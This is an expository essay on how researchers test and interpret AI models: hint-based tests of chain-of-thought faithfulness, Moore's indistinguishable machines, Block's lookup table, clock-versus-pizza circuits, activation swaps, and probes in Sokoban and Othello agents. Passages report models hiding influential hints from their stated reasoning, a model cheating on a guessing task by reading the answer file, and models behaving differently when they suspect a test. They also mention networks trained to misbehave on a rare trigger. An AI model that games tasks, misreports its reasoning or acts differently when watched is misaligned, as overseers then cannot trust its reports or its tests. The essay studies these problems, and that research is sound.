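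The tools usually revealed the relevant concepts without showing how they were connected. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found that it explicitly described the edited factor as causing the behaviour for only three. In one example, Gemma called a tool with the Twitch channel name "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder described famous streamers rather than the copying, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

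The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Such training tends to leave unusual concepts in the network's activity, so an investigator can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was visible in the prompt, so there were no unrelated concepts to find.

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activity but not change it, since changing it would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't apply to interventions. They also kept only claims about behaviours with a concrete, reproducible cause, though the tools did no better on the full set of 4,433 claims.

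### Training a model to predict itself

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own transcripts, described an edit to each prompt and trained it to say whether the edit would have changed its behaviour. They did the same with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, using claims it had generated by investigating itself. On new cases, both models then judged the effect of an edit about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the transcripts.

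The training also carried over to a different kind of test, in which a user states an opinion before asking the model to judge a moral dispute. Qwen3-8B then had to say whether its verdict would have changed without that opinion. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less on this test. It almost never answered yes when the opinion had made no difference, but it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

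A model might predict its own behaviour well because it can draw on information about its internal state, or because it has learned about its behaviour from examples, as an outsider could. To distinguish these explanations, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they swapped the models' roles. They found no sign that either model had special access to its own workings, but they note that such an advantage might appear only with more training.

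Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because their specific, confident claims about the effects of edits were often wrong.

### Stated reasons and measured causes

Researchers can compare the reasons a model writes down with causes they have planted. They first ask a multiple-choice question normally, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that such hints influenced answers without appearing in the reasoning.

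Chen and others (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across these models. The models acknowledged hints that stated someone's opinion in 53.9% of cases.

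Young's 41,832 runs amount to one run per model, question and condition. A model might switch to the hinted answer because of the extra wording, or because its answers vary anyway, in which case there would be no influence to acknowledge. Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their hint tests by running each question ten times with the hint and ten times without it. They count the hint as influential only if it makes the hinted answer at least 50 percentage points more common. Judging what counts as an acknowledgement is also difficult. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

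Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They collected many responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentioned the hint. For a small Gemma model given the professor hint, that chance was nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that many of the omissions are due to brevity. But if all the questions were alike, a mention rate of only 13% per response would produce that result, and a user who read one response would usually see no mention of the hint.

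Their stronger point is that a hint can influence a model's answer through its reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For example, the model might dwell on the facts that favour the hinted answer. In many of their tests, replacing the whole reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases where the hint wasn't mentioned, so the reasoning in those cases had helped determine the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting a model from different points in its reasoning, which can show whether a hint causes one plainly faulty step or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences.

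In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert a flawed argument for a different answer into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To pass, the model must keep its reasoning and answer consistent, or explain any change of position, both with and without the insertion. The insertion must also change its reasoning or its answer. Across 12 models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because of inconsistency. As defined, the test also fails a model that points out the flaw and keeps its original answer, which seems too harsh.

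A low rate of acknowledgement can also look worse than it is. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) told two models that the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a Gemma model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and a DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%. Gemma clearly acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses, and DeepSeek in 113 of 500. But these counts include every response, and the suggestion probably didn't change most of the answers, so they can't be compared with Young's rates, which cover only answers that switched.

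Planted hints are simple compared with the causes of ordinary behaviour. In one of CHIVE's examples, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. Moving the show to the bottom reduced this to 4 out of 30.

When a decision has several causes, measured effects need to be interpreted as carefully as stated reasons. In the email study, at least 96% of Kimi's notes mentioned protecting investors, a similar share mentioned the law, and 84% mentioned ethics. Yet removing the ethical content had a much larger effect than removing the risk to investors. Singh and colleagues suggest that Kimi overstates reasons that sound like obligations. But if several concerns can each prompt disclosure on their own, removing one will have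 little effect even if that concern is real. When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives instead, it most often put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments.

### When the model recognizes a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens any conclusion about what the model would do in ordinary use, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

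A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort a comparison between two versions of a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model discloses wrongdoing 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of the runs of a dramatic scenario, it will disclose in 65% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of the runs of a milder version, disclosure will fall to 45%. A researcher might conclude that the change in ethical content directly caused the 20-point drop, when the edit had only made the scenario look less like a test.

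Singh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the email runs in which Kimi's reasoning mentioned a possible test with those in which it didn't. Disclosure rates were nearly identical. Fewer than 10% of runs mentioned a test, and the researchers left those runs out of their main analysis.

They interpret the similar rates as a sign that Kimi noticed the artificial setting without working out what the test measured. But in at least one run, Kimi described the task in its reasoning as "a test scenario about ethical decision-making in AI", which doesn't fit that interpretation. The comparison may also be imprecise. If 10 runs mentioned a test and 90 didn't, the difference in disclosure rates would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction.

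A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so sorting runs by what the reasoning contains could put some of the aware runs in the wrong group. Even if every run were sorted correctly, the comparison alone would not show that suspicion changed Kimi's decision, because whatever made Kimi suspicious in some runs might also have affected what it decided.

A more direct method is to change how much the scenario looks like a test and leave the decision the same, but it is difficult to change only that. In another of Singh and colleagues' cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by guessing, but could cheat by reading the file that contained it. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment reduced cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%. It also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating.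 The 20-point drop combines both effects, so the effect of the test setting alone may have been larger.

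## When the same behaviour comes from different computations

Behavioural tests would still have two limits even if a tester had dealt with every difficulty described so far, including models that behave differently when an input looks like a test. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and a network may do something different on the rest. Two networks can also give the same output for every input but compute it in different ways.

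### Machines that a finite test cannot tell apart

In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about an unknown machine by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. Each of his machines has a finite number of internal states. An input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, there is a second machine that gives the same results in that experiment but different results in another.

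Suppose two lamps each have one button. Lamp A comes on at the first press, goes off at the second, and keeps alternating. Lamp B does the same for 999 presses, but stays on at the thousandth and every press after that. A tester who presses each button 999 times gets identical records. A thousandth press would expose lamp B, but not a lamp that first breaks the pattern at press 1,001.

A tester can conclude more from a machine's behaviour if they know the maximum number of internal states it could have. Lamp A needs only two states, but lamp B needs 1,000 because it counts presses. If two machines with $m$ and $n$ states ever behave differently, some sequence of at most $m+n-2$ inputs will show the difference. For these lamps, that limit is 1,000. So if a tester knows that a lamp has at most 50 states and it matches lamp A for 50 presses, the tester can conclude that it will always match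 lamp A.

With more buttons, the tester would have to try every sequence of that length. Two buttons and 50 presses give about $10^{15}$ sequences. A language model running on a real computer also has a finite number of possible states, but this reasoning would require more tests than anyone could run.

Testers assume that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. This is usually reasonable for sums, because nothing distinguishes the sums the tester chose from the rest. It is much less safe for a model that can recognize tests, or for one deliberately trained to misbehave when its input contains a rare signal.

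Even endless testing may not reveal how a system works inside. Suppose lamp C cycles through four internal states that produce the outputs off, on, off and on. It gives the same output as lamp A after any number of presses, so no one could tell from a record of presses and outputs which lamp had two states and which had four.

### Two networks with the same response

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give a similar example with networks. Their first network has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit comes on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units follow this rule correctly 78% to 85% of the time. The tester sets unit 1, waits two steps, and reads it.

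If the units made no mistakes, the reading would always equal the original setting. After the first step, unit 2 depends on the starting values of units 1, 3 and 4, unit 3 on those of units 1, 2 and 4, and unit 4 on those of units 1, 2 and 3. At the second step, unit 1 combines the new values of units 2, 3 and 4. The starting values of those three units each enter twice and cancel out, while unit 1's enters three times and remains. With mistakes, the reading matches the setting 57.8% of the time.

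The second network is a chain, in which signals travel only forwards and each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. The tester sets the first unit and reads the third two steps later. The reading matches if both copies are right or both are wrong, and the probability of that is

$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578.$$

The two networks therefore respond identically, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many trials the tester runs. He and colleagues chose this pair because integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, assigns the first network 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain none.

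Recording one inner unit lets a tester tell the two networks apart. At the first step, unit 2 depends partly on unit 3 in the first network, but in the chain it copies unit 1 regardless of unit 3. If the tester sets all four units and records unit 2 after one step with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, about 17 trials should be enough for odds of 20 to 1. Recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

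Whether the two networks' outputs match also depends on when the tester reads them. After four steps instead of two, the first network's output still matches the input 51.2% of the time, while the chain's matches it 50% of the time, as chance would. Roughly 10,000 trials at that delay would give odds of 20 to 1 on which network is being tested, from outputs alone. He and colleagues prove that for any delay a tester chooses, some one-way network will match the recurrent one. But each delay may require a different one-way network, so this pair is easier to tell apart than lamps A and C.

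### Equal accuracy with different parts

He and colleagues designed that pair to match, but ordinary training also produces networks that give the same answers and differ internally. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy on the 64 possible sequences of the length they used, so a tester who saw only the final answers could not tell the networks apart, even after trying every sequence.

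Each network has six hidden units, which carry information from one digit to the next. To find out which units store whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the researchers had a network read two different openings, such as 110 and 100, and copied the values of some hidden units from the second reading into the first. The network then continued the first reading with three more digits, such as 001. The correct answer for 110001 is "odd", because it has three ones, while 100001 has two. If the copied units store this information, the network should answer "even", as though it had begun with 100.

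The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that made this swap work more than 90% of the time. That set contained two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

These sizes depend on the 90% cut-off. In one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three between two points in training because the best set of three had just crossed 90%. Two networks whose best pairs worked 89.9% and 90.1% of the time would get different sizes even if they operated in almost the same way.

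The gaps are wider in Pythia-160m, a language model that its developers trained ten times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of data. He and colleagues gave all ten versions unfinished sentences that should end with a name. In one, Mary and John are out shopping and John hands a drink to someone, who has to be Mary. The versions ranked the right name above the other between 91% and 99% of the time. The researchers then made similar swaps with *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. In one version, swapping a single head changed the answer as intended on 99.4% of prompts. In another, swapping the most effective head did so on 23.6%.

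These differences can also arise within one training run. In the version the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on, while the success of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Someone who measured only accuracy would have missed this considerable reorganization.

Counting units or heads shows where a network keeps information, but two networks could follow the same procedure and use different numbers of them. To show that the procedures differ, researchers have to describe the procedures.

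### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked for such a description in small transformers that add on a clock face with 59 hours, where the numbers return to 0 after 58. On a 12-hour clock, which is easier to picture, 3 lies 90° clockwise from the top and 10 lies at 300°.

The *clock* procedure adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°. The answer is 1, the number at 30°.

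The *pizza* procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. For every pair that adds up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 6 and 7, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network gets the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. It therefore can't distinguish 1 and 7, which should give 8, from 2 and 8, which should give 10.

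Either way, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score and chooses the highest. If $\theta_x$ is the angle of the number $x$, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c),$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score doesn't depend on $c$, so both procedures give the same answer unless that factor is zero. But the factor makes the right answer's score depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

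| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the procedures apart. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same distance between the two numbers, then divided that by how much it varied over all pairs. A ratio near 0 means that distance almost determines the score, as expected from the pizza procedure. The ratio was 0.17 for a network with fixed, uniform attention and 0.85 for one that had learned its own attention, so they classified the first as a pizza and the second as a clock. The clock procedure requires multiplying the inputs together, which learned attention allows a network to do.

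The errors were consistent with this. Trained networks usually place the numbers on several circles with different spacings, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, with zero accuracy for pairs at certain distances. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%. The clock network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

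This example is more encouraging than the lamps. The intact networks' final answers don't show the difference. But the scores behind those answers are also outputs, and a tester who can see them can detect it.

### Are the clock and the pizza different mechanisms?

Two later papers argue that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference. The disagreement matters because, if networks trained on the same task converge on one procedure, understanding one network helps researchers understand the others.

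*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, May 2025) treats clocks and pizzas as two versions of a single strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Because 59 is prime, the networks can't split the problem up this way. Instead, each group of neurons favours a range of neighbouring answers on one circle. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another, so only the right answer gets strong support from every group.

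McCracken and colleagues found that the first-layer neurons in both kinds of network fit the same simple form, the sum of a wave that depends on $a$ and a wave that depends on $b$. They compare the shared strategy to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures, so on their account the two circuits may still differ in detail.

The second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), goes further. It examines the neurons associated with a single circle in networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. The activity of these neurons should place every pair of numbers on the edge of a circle if the network had already added the angles, but fill a disc if it had averaged the two points. The pairs filled a disc in both networks, including the supposed clock, and two dimensions accounted for more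 than 99% of the variation.

They also proved that the clock arrangement can't arise at this stage if the neurons have the simple wave form and treat $a$ and $b$ symmetrically. They report that these conditions nearly always hold, and conclude that the true clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. But a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, arranged the pairs on a doughnut-shaped surface rather than a disc.

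The disc is strong evidence against the original account of how the "clock" network begins its calculation. The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 could still come from different computations, because two networks can start from the same disc and use it differently in later steps. The disc doesn't test Kantamneni and Tegmark's proposal that much larger language models add with a clock, since all these networks were small and learned only addition.

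Whether the two networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on how closely we describe them.

| Description | Do the two networks match? |
|---|---|
| The function they compute | Yes, both add modulo 59 |
| The overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The arrangement of pairs in the first layer | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How the right answer's score varies with distance | No |
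| The individual weights | No |

McCracken and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they compared networks at different levels, referring to Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. They place the strategy they think the networks share at the computational level. But it describes a way of finding the sum, so it seems to fit better as a rough description at the algorithmic level. Three levels may be too few here, because most of the dispute is within the algorithmic level.

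How detailed a description needs to be depends on what it is for. Saying that the network narrows down the answer on several circles is enough to explain why losing one circle does limited damage. Predicting which sums will then fail requires knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza algorithm fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle.

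### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a list. His target was the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible.
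2. A machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far, and give the next line as its reply. It would then have the capacity to respond sensibly to anything for an hour.
3. This machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.
4. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the system produces its replies.

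To make the replies convincing, the programmers might base them on a particular person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

Critics can reject the third premise by insisting that intelligence is the capacity to respond well, however the responses are produced. Block answers with the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We would stop calling him a genius once we knew his method, which suggests that our ordinary idea of intelligence takes the method into account. Block allows that Martians who think very differently from us could be intelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of process, and he admits that he can't say exactly what the table lacks.

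A claim about mechanism doesn't depend on the third premise. Even someone who considers the table intelligent must accept that Aunt Bertha thinks of her replies, while the table retrieves them.

The first premise depends heavily on the words "in principle". Suppose a message can contain only the 26 letters and the space. The number of possible messages of 100 characters is

$$27^{100} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{143}.$$

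Most of these messages are gibberish, but if just one in $10^{100}$ needed its own reply, the table would still have more than $10^{43}$ entries. A network with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers in which to store them. So no real model can hold a conversation by looking up replies in a complete table.

On a small task, a modest network could store every answer in a table. The 59-hour clock has only 3,481 pairs of numbers, and there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The best way to rule out a table is to withhold some pairs from training and test the network on them, because a table would have no entries for those pairs.

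Storage limits don't rule out shortcuts either, because a short rule can cover a vast number of inputs. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s with only about 200 lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them, and Block notes that it was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. The rule "always add in base ten" also gives an answer to every sum, and it takes up no more room than a correct procedure.

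Block points out that the programmers could make a table for a conversation of any length, but a table made for one hour contains no replies for the second. As with Moore's lamps, for each finite test there is an impostor that would pass it, but it doesn't follow that one finite table would pass every test.

### Errors, timing and simplicity

More detailed tests could detect many systems that imitate a behaviour using a different computation. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, discusses a robot that uses a table to imitate a person. He accepts that the robot could pass a test that only compares what it hears with what it says, but thinks that tests of the steps in between could expose it. He mentions response times and eye-tracking as measurements that researchers might adapt.

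Response time can distinguish between some explanations. A person who adds by column should take longer when there are more carries, whereas someone recalling memorized sums should take about the same time regardless of carries. Timing is less informative for an ordinary transformer, which does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word or piece of a word, however hard the question is. For models that write out their reasoning, the length of that reasoning may be more informative, although it also depends on how the model learned to write.

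Errors are often more useful than correct answers for identifying which method a network uses. The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers represented at nearly opposite points on a circle because of how it adds, just as a network that adds in base ten will answer 89 to 27 + 62 in base nine.

However, finer tests don't defeat Block's argument completely. His programmers could add Aunt Bertha's hesitations and occasional mistakes to the stored replies. The table would become even larger, but the argument would be the same. Bonard can avoid this problem because he also counts brain recordings and comparable measurements of a network's activity as tests of behaviour. These measurements are a sensible way to expose the robot, but they involve looking inside it.

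We can also choose between explanations that fit the same outputs by preferring the simpler one. After 999 ordinary presses, we can reasonably prefer lamp A to lamp B, because lamp B needs 998 more states to produce the same record. For the same reason, a short general procedure explains success on a huge range of sums better than a table of them all.

But people mean different things by "simpler". The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. Bonard applies a version of this rule to AI, recommending that we not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its results. When a model has passed only a few tests, this rule favours the shortcut. As the tests become more varied, the shortcut explanation needs more and more exceptions, and eventually the general ability becomes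 the simpler explanation in the ordinary sense. There is no agreed point at which that happens.

Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't help when the explanations are of similar length. The formulas for the clock and the pizza differ by one factor, and a network may not learn the one a person finds easier to write down.

### When a decision rule is enough

For many purposes, people don't need to know the mechanism. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle complaints mainly needs to know what the agent will do with different customers. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) give the example of two such agents that both earn a "satisfied" rating. One asks questions and works out a solution, and the other immediately offers a refund. A tester can tell them apart by making the complaints harder and checking whether the conversations get longer. An agent whose conversations stay the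 same length is probably following a script.

Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should test AI agents in this way because success rates hide differences in strategy. They cite work in which a simple controller for a walking robot did about as well on standard tests as controllers trained by reinforcement learning, even though it followed a fixed rhythm and ignored its sensors. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. This showed that the trained controllers relied on their sensors, without anyone having to inspect the networks.

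They also define what a behavioural test has to achieve. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of a policy $\pi$, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be some property of interest, such as its strategy. The score doesn't identify the property if there are two policies with

$$M(\pi_A)=M(\pi_B) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B).$$

A good behavioural test gives different results for any two policies that differ in $\phi$. Two agents that would act identically in every situation have the same policy, even if one uses a table and the other a calculation, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues regard behavioural tests and the study of a network's internal workings as complementary, though they say that findings about internal components are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across many settings.

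Someone who cares only about behaviour may still have a practical reason to investigate the mechanism. A decision rule that fits 999 presses may fail on the thousandth, but a person who opened lamp B and found a counter could predict that the light would stay on.

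## Checking a behavioural conclusion inside the network

Once behavioural tests have narrowed the explanations to two or three, a researcher can look inside the network for the steps that each one implies. For example, a model that answers "Austin" to the question "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" may have memorized that answer, or it may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of these explanations on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas and replaced it with activity that represented California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the model had memorized the answer to the whole question, the replacement should not have led it to California's capital, because it would not have used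 the state to find the answer.

The method has four steps:

1. State the claim about mechanism so that it names an intermediate quantity, here the state.
2. Find where the network's activity represents that quantity.
3. Change the quantity there and leave the input alone.
4. Compare the new output with the one the claim predicts.

The most useful predictions are of a particular wrong answer, such as "Sacramento", that random damage to the network would hardly ever produce. A change of answer alone is weak evidence, because damage to almost any part of a network can spoil its output.

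### Copying activity from one run into another

In an *interchange intervention*, the replacement activity comes from the same network's run on a different input. The swaps He and colleagues made in Pythia-160m were interchange interventions. They also looked for the attention heads that carry the answer in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using the same kind of unfinished sentence. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, so the missing name is "Mary". They paired each of these *base* prompts with a *donor* prompt that differed only in the repeated name. In the donor prompt for this example, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

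To test a set of heads, they took these steps:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and record what the chosen heads output at the last word.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, but overwrite the outputs of those heads with the recorded ones.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Check whether the model now ranks "John" above "Mary".

Everything else that the later layers receive comes from the base prompt, so a preference for "John" must have come through the swapped heads.

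He and colleagues did this on 2,048 pairs of prompts for all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. Three heads were enough to switch the answer in more than 90% of prompt pairs. No single head or pair of heads among the model's 144 was enough, so not every swap produces this effect.

The swap shows that the answer passes through these heads, but not how the network computes it. Earlier layers might already have determined the name, with these heads only passing it on. Testing that would require more swaps in those earlier layers.

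### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the level impossible to finish, so it helps to plan ahead. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a kind of agent that plays the game well and solves more levels when given extra time to compute before moving. Its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. The extra time might still let it improve a plan, or it might help for another reason, such as letting information spread further across the network.

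Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these agents. They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

Researchers trained linear probes on the agent's internal activity to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that the agent would never do so. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, yet they did far better than probes that used the visible board.

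The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The arrows matched the agent's later moves better as the rounds went on, so the extra computation improved something that looks like a plan.

Bush and colleagues altered the arrows to find out whether the agent acts on them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe has a pattern of numbers for each possible answer. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

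| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe patterns worked much better on average than the random patterns used as controls, but the controls varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the five sets of random patterns had an average success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. These levels offer only two sensible routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one may make it take the long one. The result for the box's route at layer 3 is more convincing, because random patterns hardly ever worked there.

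These interventions are good evidence that the arrows influence what the agent does, but the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the arrows first trace an obvious but impossible route, then change to a longer one that works. That looks like evaluation, but they did not change a predicted consequence to test whether the agent would drop the plan.

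In snapshots from the first 50 million training steps, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This fits the planning explanation, though the benefit and the probes' accuracy could both have increased simply because the agent was getting better at the game.

### A readable Othello board that new tasks barely use

Vafa and colleagues' adaptation scores gave little evidence that networks trained on Othello use the board state when they learn new tasks. Yet researchers can decode the board state almost perfectly from such a network's activations, and can change its moves by editing the board state encoded there.

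Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

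They then tried to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but a more flexible two-layer probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The same activity therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

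A probe can get part of the board right from very simple information, however. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well a predictor could do if it knew who had played on each square and when, but ignored the rule that later moves flip discs. It reached an accuracy of 0.81. Garg calls this the *floor* and measures a probe by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

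The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is 1. In Garg's own test, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986, which closed 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. A linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below its floor of 0.80, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its record of the board. They added a probe's pattern to change one disc in that record from the opponent's to the player's own, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. When the researchers made an occupied square empty instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

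These results can be consistent with the weak adaptation scores because the two kinds of test measure different things. Editing the board shows what the trained network uses to predict moves, while the adaptation test shows what the network's answers to a new question depend on after fine-tuning has changed it. The network's activity contains more than the board, including which discs have just flipped. If the new answers depend partly on this extra information, two lists of moves that lead to the same board can get different answers, even though a probe would read the same board from both. Vafa and colleagues make the related point that probes can't show which of several readable descriptions a network uses.

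Predicting moves may not always require the whole board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule might often be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was still using it.

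Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has converged on defining it as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state, in this case the board. By that definition, the Othello network has a world model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models they trained on the game. Vafa and colleagues also require that the board guide what the network learns next.

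A more direct test would combine the two methods on one network. A researcher could fine-tune the network to say which colour has more discs, choose a position where one disc decides the majority, and edit the network's activity so that it represents that disc as the other colour. If the fine-tuned network uses this internal representation of the board, its answer should change.

### Adding without carrying

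Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic traced the calculation and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

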